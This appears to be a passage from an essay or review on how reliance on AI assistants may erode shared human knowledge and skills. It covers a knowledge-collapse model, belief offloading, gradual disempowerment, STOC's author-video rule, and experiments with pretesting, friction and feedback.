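The AI in the model gives advice about particular cases. Suppose that a doctor's general knowledge is right 80 per cent of the time, and that hard work raises her chance of reading the case correctly from 50 to 80 per cent. She needs both, so hard work raises her chance of success from 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. Now suppose that an AI alone reads the case correctly 85 per cent of the time, and that hard work would raise this to 90. She succeeds 68 per cent of the time without the extra work and 72 per cent with it, so she may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Her patients do better than before, but she no longer adds much to what other doctors know. (These numbers are invented.)

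People in the model choose how hard to work before the AI's advice arrives, so expecting the advice is enough to reduce their effort. This resembles the word-list experiments, except that people in the model always get the advice, so the model does not describe someone who has an assistant but does not consult it.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of shared knowledge, E is what people's work adds to it, and v is how much the world changes, then

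next period's knowledge = 1 / (v + 1/(X + E))

With v at 0.1, people must add 5 per period to keep the level of knowledge, X, at 5, but only 0.5 to keep it at 2. A society that contributes less can therefore settle at a lower level of knowledge instead of losing all of it.

General knowledge disappears completely only if, as it declines, people's contributions fall faster than the amount needed to maintain it. This can happen because understanding a particular case is worth less to someone with poor general knowledge, so people work less and general knowledge falls further. In the basic model, effort e lowers a person's payoff by e^α/α, and society can get stuck with no general knowledge only if α is below 1.25. This means that when knowledge is already very low, a 10 per cent fall in the benefit of effort must reduce effort by more than about a third. If people respond that strongly, a sufficiently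 accurate AI eventually destroys general knowledge, whatever its starting level. If they respond less strongly, AI only reduces it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and his co-authors do not estimate how strongly people respond. The earlier experiments on effort can't settle this either, because they show that people spend less time on a question when an AI seems sure of the answer, but not how much the benefit of spending time has fallen.

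Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats or on company websites. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems and sharing those solutions. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model's central mechanism would fail if people generally used saved time this way.

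Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a drastic remedy based on the model. Governments would first suspend AI systems that give personalised advice until shared knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit the systems' accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. It would also preserve people's reasons to learn by making their advice worse, which is hard to justify to a patient whose doctor would have done better with a more accurate tool. In the model, pooling human knowledge more effectively, for example through good public forums, makes people better off without reducing the accuracy of AI advice.

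### When many people ask the same assistant

People who share a source may also share its mistakes. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence them. In their model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people learn less accurately about at least one aspect of the world. Similarly, when a patient gets a second opinion that matches the first, the agreement is much weaker evidence that the first doctor is reliable if both doctors asked the same assistant.

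*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) examines how such influence takes hold in a single person. Under its definition, a person offloads a belief when they adopt it partly because of what an AI told them, reason or act on it, and continue to be guided by it later. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to shop, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer shops there regularly and gradually comes to seem, and feel, part of a "posh" group, although a cheaper shop would have fitted their values better.

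Guingrich and colleagues distinguish this from delegation, in which a person lets an AI gather the arguments but decides for herself. Delegation reduces self-reliance but leaves self-government intact. The three conditions do not capture this distinction very well, because a student who carefully checks a chatbot's explanation, accepts it and uses it for years also satisfies all three. The distinction seems to depend on whether she would change her mind if she had good reason to, which the conditions do not include.

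The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Belief offloading also requires an AI's output, so it may result from using AI but not from merely having it available. Someone who doesn't form an opinion on a policy because she could ask an AI has not offloaded a belief, since she doesn't have one yet.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from knowledge to power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes, for example, has a reason to educate them. That reason weakens as AI replaces people in more roles. Companies that profit from this shift can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes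 the shift harder to resist. People could eventually lose their influence over society permanently, even if no AI seizes power.

Most of this argument is about AI doing work that people used to do, but one step depends only on what people expect. Kulveit and colleagues call it "Anticipatory Disinvestment". They argue that people and companies will invest less in human skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before AI is good enough to do so, and that the resulting lack of skilled people will make AI more necessary. The engineering students who wondered whether programming would still be worth learning were facing this decision.

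Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and past technologies have developed in response to such pressure. Jedlička also stresses that expectations can have large effects, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expecting AI to make a skill worthless could likewise be self-fulfilling, or could provoke a movement to protect the skill.

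The objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist, and argue that competitors who don't resist will displace them. Whether this happens depends partly on whether a community can set rules for all its members.

### A conference that asks authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting, and *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons for them. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, and authors can do so without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

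Here AI adds a good deal to general knowledge, unlike in the basic model of knowledge collapse, where it adds nothing. The danger is that people may not understand what it has added. If nobody can explain a proof, other researchers will find it harder to see why it matters or what to try next.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* requires a 20 to 30 minute video for each submission, in which an author explains the problem, the results and the ideas behind the proofs. The author must appear on screen and the talk must reflect the authors' own understanding, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. STOC's *Call for Papers* also allows authors to use AI to prepare the paper, as long as they disclose any substantial use.

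The rules therefore allow authors to depend on AI but expect them to be able to answer for the result, which is closer to self-government than to self-reliance. The rules also affect behaviour in advance, because authors who know they will have to explain a proof have a reason to study it while working on it. The video is an imperfect test, since an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions.

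There is no evidence yet on whether the rule improves understanding. It did not keep the number of submissions down, although the committee relied mainly on a limit of five papers per author for that. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list contains 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours per person if the 99 committee members split them evenly.

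### What different remedies protect

Trying to answer a question before looking it up protects people's sense of what they know. In the web search experiments, people who had to write down their own answers first were less confident about a later quiz. Akgun and Toker (2024), in *Evaluating the Effect of Pretesting with Conversational AI on Retention*, tested whether trying first also helps people learn from ChatGPT. They gave students a statistics problem that went beyond what their course had covered. Some could use ChatGPT at once, and others had to attempt the problem first. On a later test, the students who had tried first scored 92 per cent on average and the others 79, a very large difference (d ≈ 1.5).

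The analysis covers only 60 students. Akgun and Toker also excluded students who were supposed to try first but left the questions blank, which may have removed less diligent students from only the try-first group. Both groups used ChatGPT, so the study compares two ways of using it. Still, Kewenig and colleagues describe a similar result. Students who had to produce ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without it.

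Delays make asking less attractive, so by the earlier rule for looking things up, people should answer from memory more often. People who expect a slow tool also have more reason to learn, so a delay could affect them before they ask anything. Slower access improved memory in the copying experiments, but a delay only helps if people use it well, and the economics students who had to wait for an AI tutor did not clearly benefit.

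*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* tested six ways of making a chatbot less convenient, with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One version made people draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. Another showed its reply for only 15 seconds at a time, and a third showed it only while people held down four keys. All six versions made the tasks take more time and effort, and people felt that the text was more their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. Feeling that a text is one's own is weak evidence of having thought more about the topic, because holding down keys makes copying difficult but doesn't require any such thought.

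Metacognitive feedback is meant to help people control their own use of AI without restricting it. In the trial by Maier and colleagues, it reduced requests for full answers and seemed to interrupt a habit. After asking for one full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56 per cent of the time with feedback and 70 per cent without it. People given feedback also scored higher on the final test, but that gain is uncertain because the researchers used a one-tailed test and the margin of error just includes no effect. They did not become detectably better at predicting their scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The feedback may have worked mainly by reminding people to do more of the work themselves, which would protect practice more than self-knowledge.

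Kewenig and colleagues tried to protect people's control over the purpose of their work. They asked 297 workers to write two business documents with AI. For the first document, some workers had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better documents, and their advantage persisted in the second task, when they used the ordinary assistant. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance. Also, everyone had AI for both tasks, so the study can't show whether people became better at writing on their own.

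Most of these remedies do little for someone who has an assistant but doesn't use it. Feedback on her requests, for example, can't help if she hasn't made any. Expecting help to be available may still lead her to learn less. The best-tested way to change that expectation is to warn her that she will have to manage without help, as in the word-list experiments. A school could do this by announcing at the start of a course that students will take an exam without AI.

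Remedies can also conflict with autonomy, depending on who imposes them. A student who sets her chatbot to ask for her own answer first decides for herself how to rely on it, but if her school requires that setting, the school makes the decision for her. If users can choose, many might switch such a feature off, since the workers who had to specify their goals found the AI less helpful even though they wrote better documents. To choose well, users need to know what they would lose by switching it off.
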